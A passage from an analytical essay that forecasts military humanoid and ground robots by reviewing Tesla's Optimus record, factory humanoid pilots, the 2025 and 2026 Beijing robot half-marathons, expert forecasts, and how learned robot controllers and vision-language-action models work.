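The biggest reason to expect military robots sooner is that armies accept failures no taxi company could. Cruise had to stop its service after a single accident in October 2023, in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and it never recovered. Ukrainian units keep sending supply robots even where only one in five may arrive. On a route with 100 steps, that success rate requires only 98.4% reliability per step. War can also greatly speed up deployment. Brooks's own example is the German V-2 rocket, which went into use in September 1944 and often missed its target by kilometres. Germany launched more than 3,000 armed V-2s in the eight months before it surrendered.

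This tolerance depends on who the mistake harms. A commander can accept losing a load of ammunition, but he will be much less willing to risk a gun firing at his own soldiers, as the US Army's caution with SWORDS showed. Some armies may care much less about errors that kill civilians, so the least careful army will probably be the first to let ground robots choose their own targets.

An enemy makes the problem harder. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. An army that found such a trick would use it every day, so a situation that was rare in testing would become common in combat. A million good test miles last month would also be weak evidence about next month if the enemy had since learned what confuses the robot.

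Robotaxis also rely on conditions that a front line lacks. Waymo maps a city with human-driven cars before it offers rides there, but shelling can change a road overnight. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, several companies design their cars to reach a safe state, usually by pulling over, if they can't contact a remote assistant in time. Crews in Ukraine already risk losing robots that stop when the link drops. Without the link, a robot also loses the human help that raises a mediocre success rate to a good one.

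For milestone 2, self-driving across contested terrain, tolerance for failure may well help more than enemy interference hurts. A cheap vehicle that often gets lost is still worth having if nobody is aboard. Tolerance for failure may also outweigh interference for a crude version of milestone 3, used where a commander regards everyone in front of the gun as an enemy. It helps much less with milestone 5, because searching a house takes far more than 100 steps, with other soldiers in the next room, and many of the mistakes can't be undone. Self-driving cars took 13 years to go from a closed course to paying passengers, and nobody has yet shown a robot doing most of an infantry soldier's work even on a closed course.

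## Tesla's Optimus and humanoids in factories

A factory is a fairly controlled setting for a humanoid, and a technician can walk over when the robot stops. A humanoid that can't do useful work there is unlikely to do it under fire, although one that can may still be far from ready for combat. Tesla's Optimus is the best case for comparing promises with results, because Musk has been giving dates for it since 2021 and Tesla has far more money and factory space than Foundation.

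### What Tesla promised

The table lists the main promises. Fortune (2022) reported the first date for sales, and Morris (2024) reported the 2024 statements. The production targets for 2025 come from Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, and from Quartr's *Tesla (TSLA) Tesla All-Hands summary*. The later promises come from Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), eWeek's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026), ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) and 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

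| Date of statement | Promise | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype | 2022 | Met in autumn 2022 |
| September 2022 | People can "probably" buy an Optimus | 2025–2027 | Not yet on sale |
| April 2024 | Optimus at work in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Missed |
| April 2024 | Deliveries to other companies | 2025 | Missed |
| July 2024 | "Genuinely useful" robots in low production for Tesla | 2025 | Missed. Musk admitted in January 2026 that none were doing useful work |
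| July 2024 | "Hopefully", high production for other companies | 2026 | Out of reach |
| January 2025 | 10,000 robots | End of 2025 | Missed |
| March 2025 | 5,000 robots | End of 2025 | Missed |
| October 2025 | A production line for a million robots a year | End of 2026 | The line has started, at a small fraction of that rate |
| April 2026 | Production starts in Fremont, California | July or August 2026 | Roughly met |
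| April 2026 | Optimus is useful outside Tesla | 2027 | Open |
| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week | End of 2027 | Open |
| October 2026 | First deliveries to other companies | About the end of 2027 | Open |

Tesla has kept, at least roughly, its promises to show a prototype and start a production line, but it has missed every deadline so far for the robots to do useful work. Since 2024, Musk has predicted that the first outside customers were about one or two years away, moving the date from 2025 to 2026 and then to about the end of 2027.

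He has become more cautious, though. In January 2026 he predicted an "agonizingly slow" start to production (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). In October he told investors not to expect large-scale sales in 2027.

Problems with the hands seem to have been the main reason Tesla missed its target of 5,000 robots for 2025. The website TeslaMagz reports that the company accumulated robot bodies without finished hands and cut the target to roughly 2,000. Tom's Hardware relayed claims from suppliers that production had stopped. Both accounts are second-hand, and Tesla does not appear to have published a final count. Any such count would be unclear unless Tesla said whether it included robots without hands.

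Tesla's demonstrations had given a better impression. At an event in October 2024, Optimus robots mingled with guests and served drinks, but people were helping to operate them, according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024).

### Optimus in autumn 2026

On 21 October 2026 Tesla announced that it had started making Optimus in Fremont, in the space where it used to build the Model S and Model X. It called these its first production-quality robots and said the manufacturing process was fit for a commercial product, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026). It did not say how many it was making. The line is designed to make a million robots a year, but Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate.

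*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarizes independent reporting from The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and managers wanted a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. If "several hundred" means 400, reaching 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 would take a 50-fold increase in 16 months, or a doubling about every three months. In a call transcript from AllMind, Musk says Optimus is the hardest product Tesla has ever tried to scale, because almost every part is new and no supply chain existed.

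Most of these robots are not yet doing productive work. Tesla uses them mainly for testing and training, and those on its factory floors do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Musk wants to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for an "Optimus Academy", where they would practise tasks and produce training data. The idea makes sense, because Tesla can collect driving data from millions of customers' cars, but nobody has a comparable fleet of humanoids. It also means Tesla could build 20,000 humanoids before any of them worked for a customer.

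The hands are still the hardest part to make. Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*, a Romanian article based on the same report, says that the hand and forearm contain more than 100 screws and other small parts, and that workers still do much of the assembly by hand. Some touch sensors have failed, so Tesla is developing a replaceable glove to hold the sensors. Durability and control are harder problems than giving the hand enough joints. Tom's Hardware gives the hand and wrist 22 degrees of freedom (independent movements), compared with roughly 20 to 27 for a human hand in McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*.

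Optimus's software has learned from more than 500,000 hours of data, but the robot can still take days to learn a basic task and may behave unpredictably in situations its training did not cover. Musk said in October that a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed would follow within a month or two.

Tesla plans to lease the first robots to warehouses that resemble its own factories, according to TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026). Leasing lets it take them back for repairs and improvements. The plan is sensible for a machine of unproven durability, but it suggests that Tesla doesn't expect the current model to cope with unfamiliar places. Lambert reports that the version Tesla means to commercialise still has to pass stricter tests of durability and reliability.

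### Humanoids in other factories

McKinsey counts about 50 companies with plans for humanoids, of which fewer than ten have reached scaled pilots or early commercial use. The robot makers supply most of the performance figures.

The best-documented trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the American company Figure AI used its second-generation robot to place sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that in 11 months its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours (about 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks), loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. BMW had said that spring that only one robot worked there at a time. Figure's targets, which are not measured averages, were to place over 99% of parts correctly in each shift and to need no human intervention. The forearm failed more often than any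 other part, which fits Tesla's experience.

Agility Robotics' two-legged robot, Digit, carries plastic totes at the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Georgia. Agility said in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 of them. That is about 200 a day over the roughly 17 months since commercial work began, and one person could probably move that many in a couple of hours. The total is good evidence that Digit can do a real job for a long time, but weaker evidence of productivity, especially without a count of the robots involved or of how often people had to help.

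Hyundai's Boston Dynamics is further from regular factory work, though it has built legged robots for decades. Its humanoid Atlas practised sorting roof racks at Hyundai's car plant near Savannah, Georgia, in 2025. As of January 2026, Hyundai planned to start using Atlas there in 2028 to put parts in the order the assembly line needs, and to move it on to assembly in 2030.

Chinese makers have placed more robots in factories, but there is little sign that theirs work much better. UBTech has supplied its Walker S series to carmakers and other manufacturers for jobs such as stacking boxes and checking quality. One of its executives told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the robots were 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks. In 2025 a Chinese car-parts company ordered nearly 100 robots from AgiBot, another large maker. That model has wheels, which are often adequate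 on a factory floor.

### What 99% reliability costs

A customer can have good reason to demand 99.99% reliability, because 99% is expensive on a production line. Suppose a plant runs 4,000 hours a year and makes one car a minute. If the whole line depends on a robot that is out of action 1% of the time, the plant loses 40 hours of production a year, or 2,400 cars. At 99.99% reliability, it loses 24 minutes, or 24 cars.

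A 99% success rate per task can still cause regular stoppages. Figure's job at BMW had a cycle time of 84 seconds, so a robot that kept pace would repeat it about 430 times in a ten-hour shift. At a 99% success rate, it would fail about four times. If a technician needed five minutes to clear each failure, the station would lose more than 20 minutes, or 3.6% of the shift. At 99.99%, the robot would fail about once every 23 shifts.

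The plant can limit the damage by keeping a stock of finished parts between stations or by having a person take over. But then it has to pay someone to stay near the robot, which cancels much of the saving that justified buying it.

### Batteries, falls and safety rules

Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey, while factory shifts last eight to twelve. Manufacturers have responded by making it quicker to swap or recharge batteries. UBTech says its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes. Boston Dynamics claims that the new Atlas, which can also swap its own batteries, runs for about four hours. Figure claims that its third-generation robot, which charges through its feet while standing on a pad, runs for five.

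Falls are a harder problem because a standing humanoid that loses power may collapse onto someone, whereas cutting the power to a malfunctioning robot arm usually makes it safe. The existing international standards, ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, deal mainly with robot arms. McKinsey describes a new standard, ISO 25785-1, as still under development. It will cover how humanoids should limit the harm from falls, behave predictably and yield when they touch people.

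Until such rules exist, most companies keep people and humanoids apart. Digit's cameras and lidar cover its whole surroundings, but in Amazon's warehouses it still had to work in partly separated areas. Agility is developing a version that detects people and can safely work beside them. Robot makers rarely publish how often their machines fall in ordinary work, so outsiders can't easily tell whether falls are becoming rare.

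### Sales that are not factory work

Many of the humanoids shipped never do a factory job. In its stock-market listing prospectus, Unitree, one of the largest makers, attributed nearly three-quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 to research and education. Some of its robots cost less than $10,000, but McKinsey judges that they have limited safety features and can carry almost nothing, so they suit laboratories and demonstrations better than industry. Other humanoids dance at shows or greet visitors. Several of UBTech's largest orders in late 2025 came from data-collection centres, where robots practise tasks much as they will in Tesla's academy.

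These are real sales that give manufacturers money and experience, but they don't show that the robots can replace workers. A university, for example, may buy one to study walking. Hours of paid work and the number of human interventions would be much better evidence than shipments.

### What an army could use

An army could reuse much of a factory humanoid's technology, including its motors, gearboxes, batteries and, at least on stairs and firm ground, its methods of walking. It would also benefit from lower prices. McKinsey puts most prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000 each and says the cost must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for humanoids to compete with human labour across the economy. At that price, a military version could be much cheaper than a Phantom, though it would still cost roughly two to four times as much as the average ground robot on Ukraine's official marketplace. An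 army at war also wouldn't have to wait for a factory safety standard, although the robot could still injure the soldiers working beside it.

Working conditions in a factory differ from those in combat. Figure's robot could repeat one task for 30,000 cars, with power and technicians close by. If it dropped a part, engineers could study the failure, change the software and see the next day whether the change had worked. An infantry robot would face a different building each day, and its engineers might never recover a machine that failed.

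These differences matter least for milestone 4, one armed humanoid in combat under human control, because an operator can make up for weak software. They matter much more for milestone 5, where the robot has no operator. Cheaper bodies and stronger hands could bring milestone 4 closer even if customers are disappointed with Optimus.

Tesla is building the factory before it has the software, which matters for milestone 6, the mass production of robot infantry. If someone develops software good enough for infantry work, a line designed to make a million humanoids a year might already be running. The line would probably still need changes, because the robots' hands wear out in warehouse work and would not last long in combat.

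## The Beijing half-marathon and forecasts that were too slow

Humanoids have improved much faster at running than at factory work. Beijing held the first half-marathon for humanoids on 19 April 2025, and the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Exactly a year later, a robot won the second race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. That was almost seven minutes under the human world record of 57:20, which Uganda's Jacob Kiplimo had set in Lisbon the month before. This result counts against the view that robots always arrive late.

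### The two races

Fortune's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that in the first race one robot fell at the starting line, another lost its head, and only four of 21 finished within the four-hour limit. Caixin Global's *Beijing’s Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They’ll Be Back* (2025) counts six finishers, probably because it includes robots that came in after the limit. Five of the finishing teams had replaced their robot during the race. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, came from X-Humanoid, a government-backed institute that built this model for the race.

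The 2026 winner, Lightning, came from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor. Yicai Global's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* reports that about 300 robots took part and gives the completion rates in the table.

| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | About 20 | More than 100 |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Winner's average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
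| Winner's falls | One | One |
| Share of robots that finished | About 30% | Over 45% |

Lightning had help that Kiplimo did not. The robot followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it (Barez, 2026, *AI robots can go rogue*). The organisers had offered to map the course for each team, and more than 70 teams joined a full rehearsal a week before the race. The rules also allowed battery changes. In the final sprint Lightning hit a barricade and fell, and it finished only after "adjustments by staff" (Yang, 2026, *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon*). People helped it back up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026).

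### Who steered

In 2025 people did nearly all the steering. A man ran ahead of Tiangong Ultra with a signalling device on his lower back, and the robot followed him. Operators with joysticks ran beside most of the others, and some robots were on leashes.

In 2026 about 40% of the robots navigated the course by themselves, and people steered the rest by remote control, according to WYSU's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026), an Associated Press report. Lightning navigated by itself. A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, but the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that the rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2. Its adjusted time of almost 58 minutes put it behind Lightning and two other self-navigating Honor robots.

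The best self-navigating robot was therefore only about two minutes slower than the best remote-controlled one. This is impressive, but a mapped lane with barriers is about the easiest place to navigate outdoors. The result is only weak evidence about milestone 2, in which a robot must navigate while an enemy is shelling the road.

Software kept the robots balanced in both groups, including the remote-controlled one. An operator with a joystick set only the direction and speed, because nobody could move some 20 joints quickly enough to keep a running robot upright.

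### How a robot learns to run

Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, said in 2025 that until about five years earlier researchers "didn't really know how to get robots to walk reliably", according to ZME Science. For decades, engineers had mostly worked out the equations for balance and written the controller by hand. Most makers of legged robots now use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to raise a score. Nearly all of the trials take place in simulation:

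1. Engineers build a virtual copy of the robot, with the right weights, joint limits and motor strengths.
2. A neural network, called the policy, reads the angle and speed of each joint, the tilt of the body and the speed the robot is supposed to reach. Typically about 50 times a second, it sends each joint a target position.
3. A computer runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. At first the policy's outputs are random and the copies all fall over.
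4. A program scores every step. It adds points for moving at the requested speed and staying upright, and subtracts them for falls, jerky movements and wasted energy.
5. A learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which scored better than expected become more likely. Then the copies try again, millions of times in total.
6. Engineers vary the physics between attempts. They change the grip of the ground, the robot's weight, the strength of its motors and the delay in its sensors, and they give it random shoves.
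7. They copy the finished network onto a real robot. If it behaves differently there, they correct the simulation and train it again.

The algorithm in step 5 searches for a policy that maximises the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the score at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the policy acts 50 times a second, a penalty two seconds away counts for about 37% of its full value. The network can therefore learn to avoid placing a foot badly when the resulting fall would come a second or two later.

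Varying the physics addresses the method's main weakness, which is that no simulation is exactly right. A policy trained on a single virtual road may exploit some quirk of that road and fail on a real one. If it has learned to run on surfaces from slippery to sticky, with both strong and weak motors, the real robot and road will probably be within the range it trained on.

The other great advantage is speed. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues used one graphics processor to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty. They then ran the policy on the real robot. By 2025, the head of China's BridgeDP Robotics was saying the company could give a humanoid basic walking skills within a week, according to Caixin Global.

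### Why the time fell so far in one year

Makers already had this training method in 2025, so it can't explain the whole gain. Fern's team sent a two-legged robot on a 5-kilometre run in 2021, and it fell twice. He said that going from 5 kilometres to a half-marathon was mainly a problem of making the hardware robust.

Heat was a large part of that problem. A motor's force rises roughly in proportion to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so twice the force means about four times the heat. A robot that can sprint for a minute may have to slow down or stop after ten. Experts who watched the 2025 race listed poor heat dissipation and fragile structures among the main faults. Du Xiaodi, an engineer at Honor, credited Lightning's result to a powerful liquid-cooling system and legs about 95 centimetres long, modelled on those of elite runners. Humanoid.guide's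 *Honor humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon in 50 minutes*, which relays Reuters, reports that Honor adapted the cooling from its phones and had worked on the robot for a year.

Stronger competition also contributed to the faster time in 2026, so the technology improved less than the one-year gain suggests. Several of China's strongest robot makers, including Unitree and AgiBot, did not enter the 2025 race themselves. (A Unitree robot started and soon fell, but a customer was running it on different software.) Five times as many teams entered in 2026, including Unitree, so the best entrant would probably have been faster even if nobody's technology had improved. The 2025 time was therefore a poor measure of what humanoids could do that spring, and extrapolating from the two results would give far too steep a trend.

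Fern thinks the 2026 result reflects Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any significant scientific advance. That seems right for the last year. But the hardware would have been little use without a controller that could keep it upright at 25 kilometres an hour, and the science behind such controllers is only a few years older.

### What AI researchers had expected

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about a very similar race. In mid-2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked when a machine with "a bipedal robot body" would be able to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets" (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The median answer was 11.8 years, so the researchers as a group gave even odds of this happening by about spring 2028.

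Lightning has in effect met this condition. At its average pace over the half-marathon, which ran through city streets, it would cover 5 kilometres in 11 minutes and 57 seconds. Berihu Aregawi set a human road record of 12:49 in 2021. The surveys asked when the task would be feasible, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A strict judge could object that Lightning never raced the fastest humans side by side and needed help after its fall, but it is hard to argue that nobody could have organised a successful 5-kilometre race by now. Since Honor needed about a year, the task may have been feasible as early as 2025.

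The 2016 forecast was therefore about two or three years too slow. This isn't a large error, because a forecast of even odds within twelve years is quite compatible with the event happening after ten. Only 28 people answered the question, all of them machine-learning researchers, and probably few of them had built a running robot.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used almost the same questions as the 2016 survey, and the next survey, in October 2023, received about 250 answers per task. From 2022 to 2023, the typical estimate for the race moved about 3.5 years earlier, although the margin of error runs from a few months to almost seven years. The 2023 median was within ten years, or before the end of 2033, and Lightning ran two and a half years after that survey.

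The same researchers were much too optimistic about laundry. The 2016 survey asked when a machine would "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The median forecast was 5.6 years, or about the beginning of 2022, when no robot could do this. Companies have since shown robots folding shirts and towels, but apparently no public test has shown one matching a shop assistant's speed and quality on mixed clothes. In 2023 the median forecast was again less than ten years away, and the typical estimate had hardly changed since 2022. The researchers also expected that a general-purpose robot could assemble any LEGO set by late 2024, which doesn't appear to have happened.

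| Task | 2016 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km | Spring 2028 | Met in substance by April 2026 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | Early 2022 | Missed, and still unproven |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Late 2024 | Apparently missed |

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, an online analysis, judged that AI had advanced faster than the surveyed researchers expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in robotics. So the surveys do not show that experts are generally too pessimistic about robots.

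### Why running came early

Running is unusually well suited to training in simulation. Simulators model a stiff leg on a hard road fairly well, a simulated fall breaks nothing, and a program can measure speed and balance at every step. Cloth bends and bunches in too many ways to simulate accurately, and assembling LEGO requires fingers that can feel when a brick clicks. Progress was faster than forecast where engineers could both simulate the task and score it automatically. That pattern makes sense, but three tasks are too few to prove a rule.

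Being able to simulate a task isn't enough on its own. Self-driving car companies also use simulation heavily, and they still missed their promised dates by years. A car's physics is easy to simulate, but other people are hard because they do things that nobody thought to put in the simulator.

Fighting includes tasks of both kinds. Keeping a gun steady on a moving robot is a physics problem, and a program can count the hits, so progress could be fast. Deciding whether someone is surrendering is much more like the hard part of driving. Engineers would have to simulate how frightened people behave and decide the right answer in each case before they could score the robot's decisions.

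### Rough ground, loads and falls

The Beijing government describes the 2026 course as having more than ten types of terrain, but its examples are flat roads, slopes, curves and narrow sections. By military standards, these are all road conditions. The organisers planned a separate outdoor obstacle challenge to test robots in simulated rescues, which suggests that they consider crossing rough ground a different skill from running on a road.

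Other outdoor tests have gone further, but few have posed the difficulties of a battlefield. In November 2025 an AgiBot A2 walked about 106 kilometres from Suzhou to Shanghai over three days, with battery changes. This was good evidence of endurance, but the route was again mostly pavements and roads. In early 2026 Unitree showed its G1 humanoid walking across a snowfield in Xinjiang at what the company said was −47 °C. Neither robot had to cross trenches or climb over rubble, and both companies chose the route and timing.

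Simulation can partly solve the problem of rough ground, because engineers can generate as many virtual stairs, slopes and loose blocks as they need. Mud is harder to simulate quickly and accurately because it gives way under the foot, grips it, and behaves differently after rain. On rough ground, a robot also has to see where to put its feet, while Lightning could rely on the next metre of road being much like the last.

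Lightning ran without a load, and its long legs suit speed. A 30-kilogram pack would make the motors work harder and produce more heat, and the robot would be harder to balance. Engineers can train the robot to handle such packs by varying its weight, so the difficulty probably lies more in motors and batteries than in control. Better cooling would help with carrying ammunition as well as with racing.

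Surviving a fall is the weakest point. Robots can learn to get up the same way they learn to run. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He et al., 2025) describes a Unitree G1 that learned to rise from its back and its front, on grassy slopes and snow as well as on flat floors. But the G1 is a small humanoid, and a policy for getting up is useful only if the robot still works after it lands. Lightning fell on a prepared road and needed people to put it back on its feet. On the front line, those people would have to leave cover.

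## General-purpose AI as the robot's controller

The controller that kept Lightning upright in Beijing could not act on an order to search a cellar, because it was trained only for balance and speed. Large language models can interpret such an order, and they have improved very quickly. Robot makers now connect these models to their machines. If poor control was the main obstacle, fast progress in general AI should soon bring fast progress in robots. If the main obstacle is the hands, that progress should help a robot that drives and shoots much more than one that has to open doors.

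### A slow planner and a fast controller

Most of these systems use one model to plan and another to control movement, because a model large enough to interpret a scene is usually too slow to steer an arm. Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), processes video, breaks an instruction into steps and tracks whether each step has worked. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, then carries out the steps. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planner can prepare the next step while the robot is still performing the current one.

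In Figure's Helix, introduced in February 2025, the planner updates seven to nine times a second, while the network that moves the upper body updates 200 times a second. In January 2026 Figure added a third network, which keeps the robot balanced and runs 1,000 times a second. When such a robot puts away a watering can, the planner chooses the shelf, the second network guides the hand to the handle, and the third shifts the robot's weight as the can leaves the table.

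### How a VLA turns pictures into movements

A VLA usually starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text from the internet. That network can connect the word "mug" with many kinds of mug, so it doesn't have to learn this from the robot's own data. *HuGe* (2026), a paper on training humanoids, describes a rival design called the world-action model, which starts from a network that predicts video. Such a model can also learn from its forecasts of what the cameras will show next.

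*CLIFT* (2026) adapts one of Google's VLAs to a humanoid. The network receives an instruction, an ordinary and a wide-angle image from the robot's head, the angles of its upper-body joints, the tilt of its torso and the height of its body. It outputs target angles for the arms and hands, plus a walking speed and direction. A separate balance controller turns these into commands for every joint.

The network plans a "chunk" of 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and makes a new plan only when the robot has finished the last one. The balance controller keeps reacting in between, but the plan for the arms stays fixed. A person running at five metres a second covers eight metres in 1.6 seconds. Engineers can shorten the chunks, though this takes more computing, and a robot that works near an enemy would probably need shorter ones.

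There are several ways to produce a chunk. Google's RT-2, an early VLA from 2023, divided each dimension of a movement into 256 steps and output the steps as if they were words. Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes AI models for other firms' robots, uses a method called flow matching. In training, engineers take a movement *a* that a person demonstrated and mix it with random noise *ε*:

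x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. The network v receives the mixture x, the value of τ, the sensor readings o and the instruction ℓ, and training adjusts it to make this error small:

‖v(x, τ, o, ℓ) − (a − ε)‖²

The difference a − ε points from the noise to the demonstrated movement. To generate a movement, the computer starts from pure noise and follows the network's directions for about ten small steps until the movement is smooth. Flow matching helps when there are two good ways to do something. If half the demonstrators went left around a vase and half went right, a network that learned the average would drive the hand into the vase, whereas flow matching can produce either path.

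The demonstrations mostly come from people who steer the robot through a task while a computer records them. A robot that only copies people has trouble recovering from its own mistakes. A small error can put its hand in a position that no demonstration covered, which makes the next error more likely, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the task's length. Fine-tuning, which is further training on data from one job, reduces the errors but must be repeated for each job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the company's fine-tuning service, in which customers upload their own recordings and get back a model adapted to their robot.

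Reinforcement learning on the real robot can go further, because the robot practises the situations its own mistakes create. Physical Intelligence did this with a model called π*0.6 in November 2025. The robot attempted tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and people took over when it went wrong. A second network estimated whether each action had made success more likely, and further training favoured the actions that helped. Physical Intelligence reported that the method more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. But each attempt takes real time and someone has to reset the task afterwards, so robots can't practise this way millions of times as they can in simulation.

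### The shortage of data

Nobody has as much recorded robot data as the text used to train language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Tesla's 500,000 hours of data for Optimus, one of the largest collections reported, equal 57 years. The comparison is rough because an hour of video contains far more information than an hour of reading, though most of that information doesn't help a robot move its hand.

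Developers are trying to get around the shortage in several ways. *HuGe* trains humanoids mainly on first-person videos that people record, and adds robot data to adapt the skills to a robot's body. AgiBot has instead used about a hundred robots to collect more than a million demonstrations of 217 tasks.

Another approach is to reduce the data needed for each new task or robot. Google's smaller On-Device 2 model typically adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Physical Intelligence reports that its π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms, even though all its training data for folding came from much smaller hobby-grade arms (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Physical Intelligence*, 2026).

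Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 model can attempt a new task after receiving a single recording of it that lasts 3 to 12 seconds, without any further training. *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi* (Bai, 2026) reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks, which rose to 83% after ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task. The company says it didn't design the model to learn this way and can't fully explain why it does. Language models also turned out to learn from examples in a prompt, so this is some evidence that robot models improve with scale in a similar way. But the tasks were simple, such as opening a zip or a lid, and took only seconds, and the model failed too often for most uses. Generalist AI calls the absolute performance modest, according to Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026).

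### What the newest models can do

The developers measured the success rates in the table themselves. The figures for Gemini Robotics 2 come from Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*, a Dutch report, and the figure for its successor comes from Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026).

| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GR00T N1, March 2025 | Tasks on a humanoid's upper body | 76.8% |
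| The same, with a tenth of the demonstrations | The same tasks | 42.6% |
| AgiBot GO-1, March 2025 | Complex tasks with two arms | Over 60% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, July 2026 | Precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, July 2026 | Packing tools with a two-fingered gripper | 78.9% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, July 2026 | Unscrewing with a five-fingered hand | 92% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, July 2026 | Screwing in with a five-fingered hand | 36% |
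| Gemini Robotics 2.5, November 2026 | Sorting parts in two Mercedes-Benz factories | 96% |

The tests differ too much to rank the results, and Nvidia and AgiBot have had well over a year to improve on their figures. But Google's results suggest quick progress. In the Mercedes-Benz pilot, the humanoid Apollo 2 worked on active production lines in Hungary and Germany, taking loose metal brackets out of bins and putting them in trays in the order each car needed. It corrected some of its own mistakes.

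The accounts of the pilot don't give the number of attempts, so we can't tell how precise the 96% success rate is. If the robot succeeded 48 times out of 50, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 87% to 99%. It also matters whether the figure refers to single parts or whole trays. At 96% per part, a robot that didn't correct its mistakes would fill a ten-part tray without error only about two-thirds of the time.

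DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeds 30% to 100% more often than earlier versions, depending on the task. If these are relative gains, the earlier versions succeeded at most about 77% of the time on those tasks, and at most 50% where the rate doubled. Improving on those rates may be easier than going from 96% to near perfection, which Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects to be difficult. His colleague Carolina Parada says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at a few jobs and competence at many (UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*), but robots serving as infantry would need both.

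Performance in unfamiliar places is harder to judge. The July video of Gemini Robotics 2 showed fully autonomous robots in real time, but Google had trained the model for every task in it, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. Physical Intelligence ran a better test in April 2025 by having robots running its π0.5 model clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Once the training data covered about 100 places, the model did almost as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. This kind of model therefore seems to generalise better to new places than to new tasks. However, the test covered only homes, and nobody in them was trying to stop the robot.

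Comparisons with human speed are rare. Version 2.5 works 20% to 30% faster than its predecessor, but Google doesn't seem to have published a comparison with a factory worker. In July, Parada admitted that the robots still needed more speed and precision to reach human dexterity. Physical Intelligence plays one customer's video at double speed, which suggests that the robot is slow.

### Tests that the companies don't run

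RoboArena, a project of seven academic institutions, compares models on real robot arms. An evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs two models without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The first round, in 2025, collected more than 600 such comparisons of seven models. The method keeps developers from choosing a table and lighting that suit their own model, but it mainly ranks the models, and the top-ranked one can still fail often.

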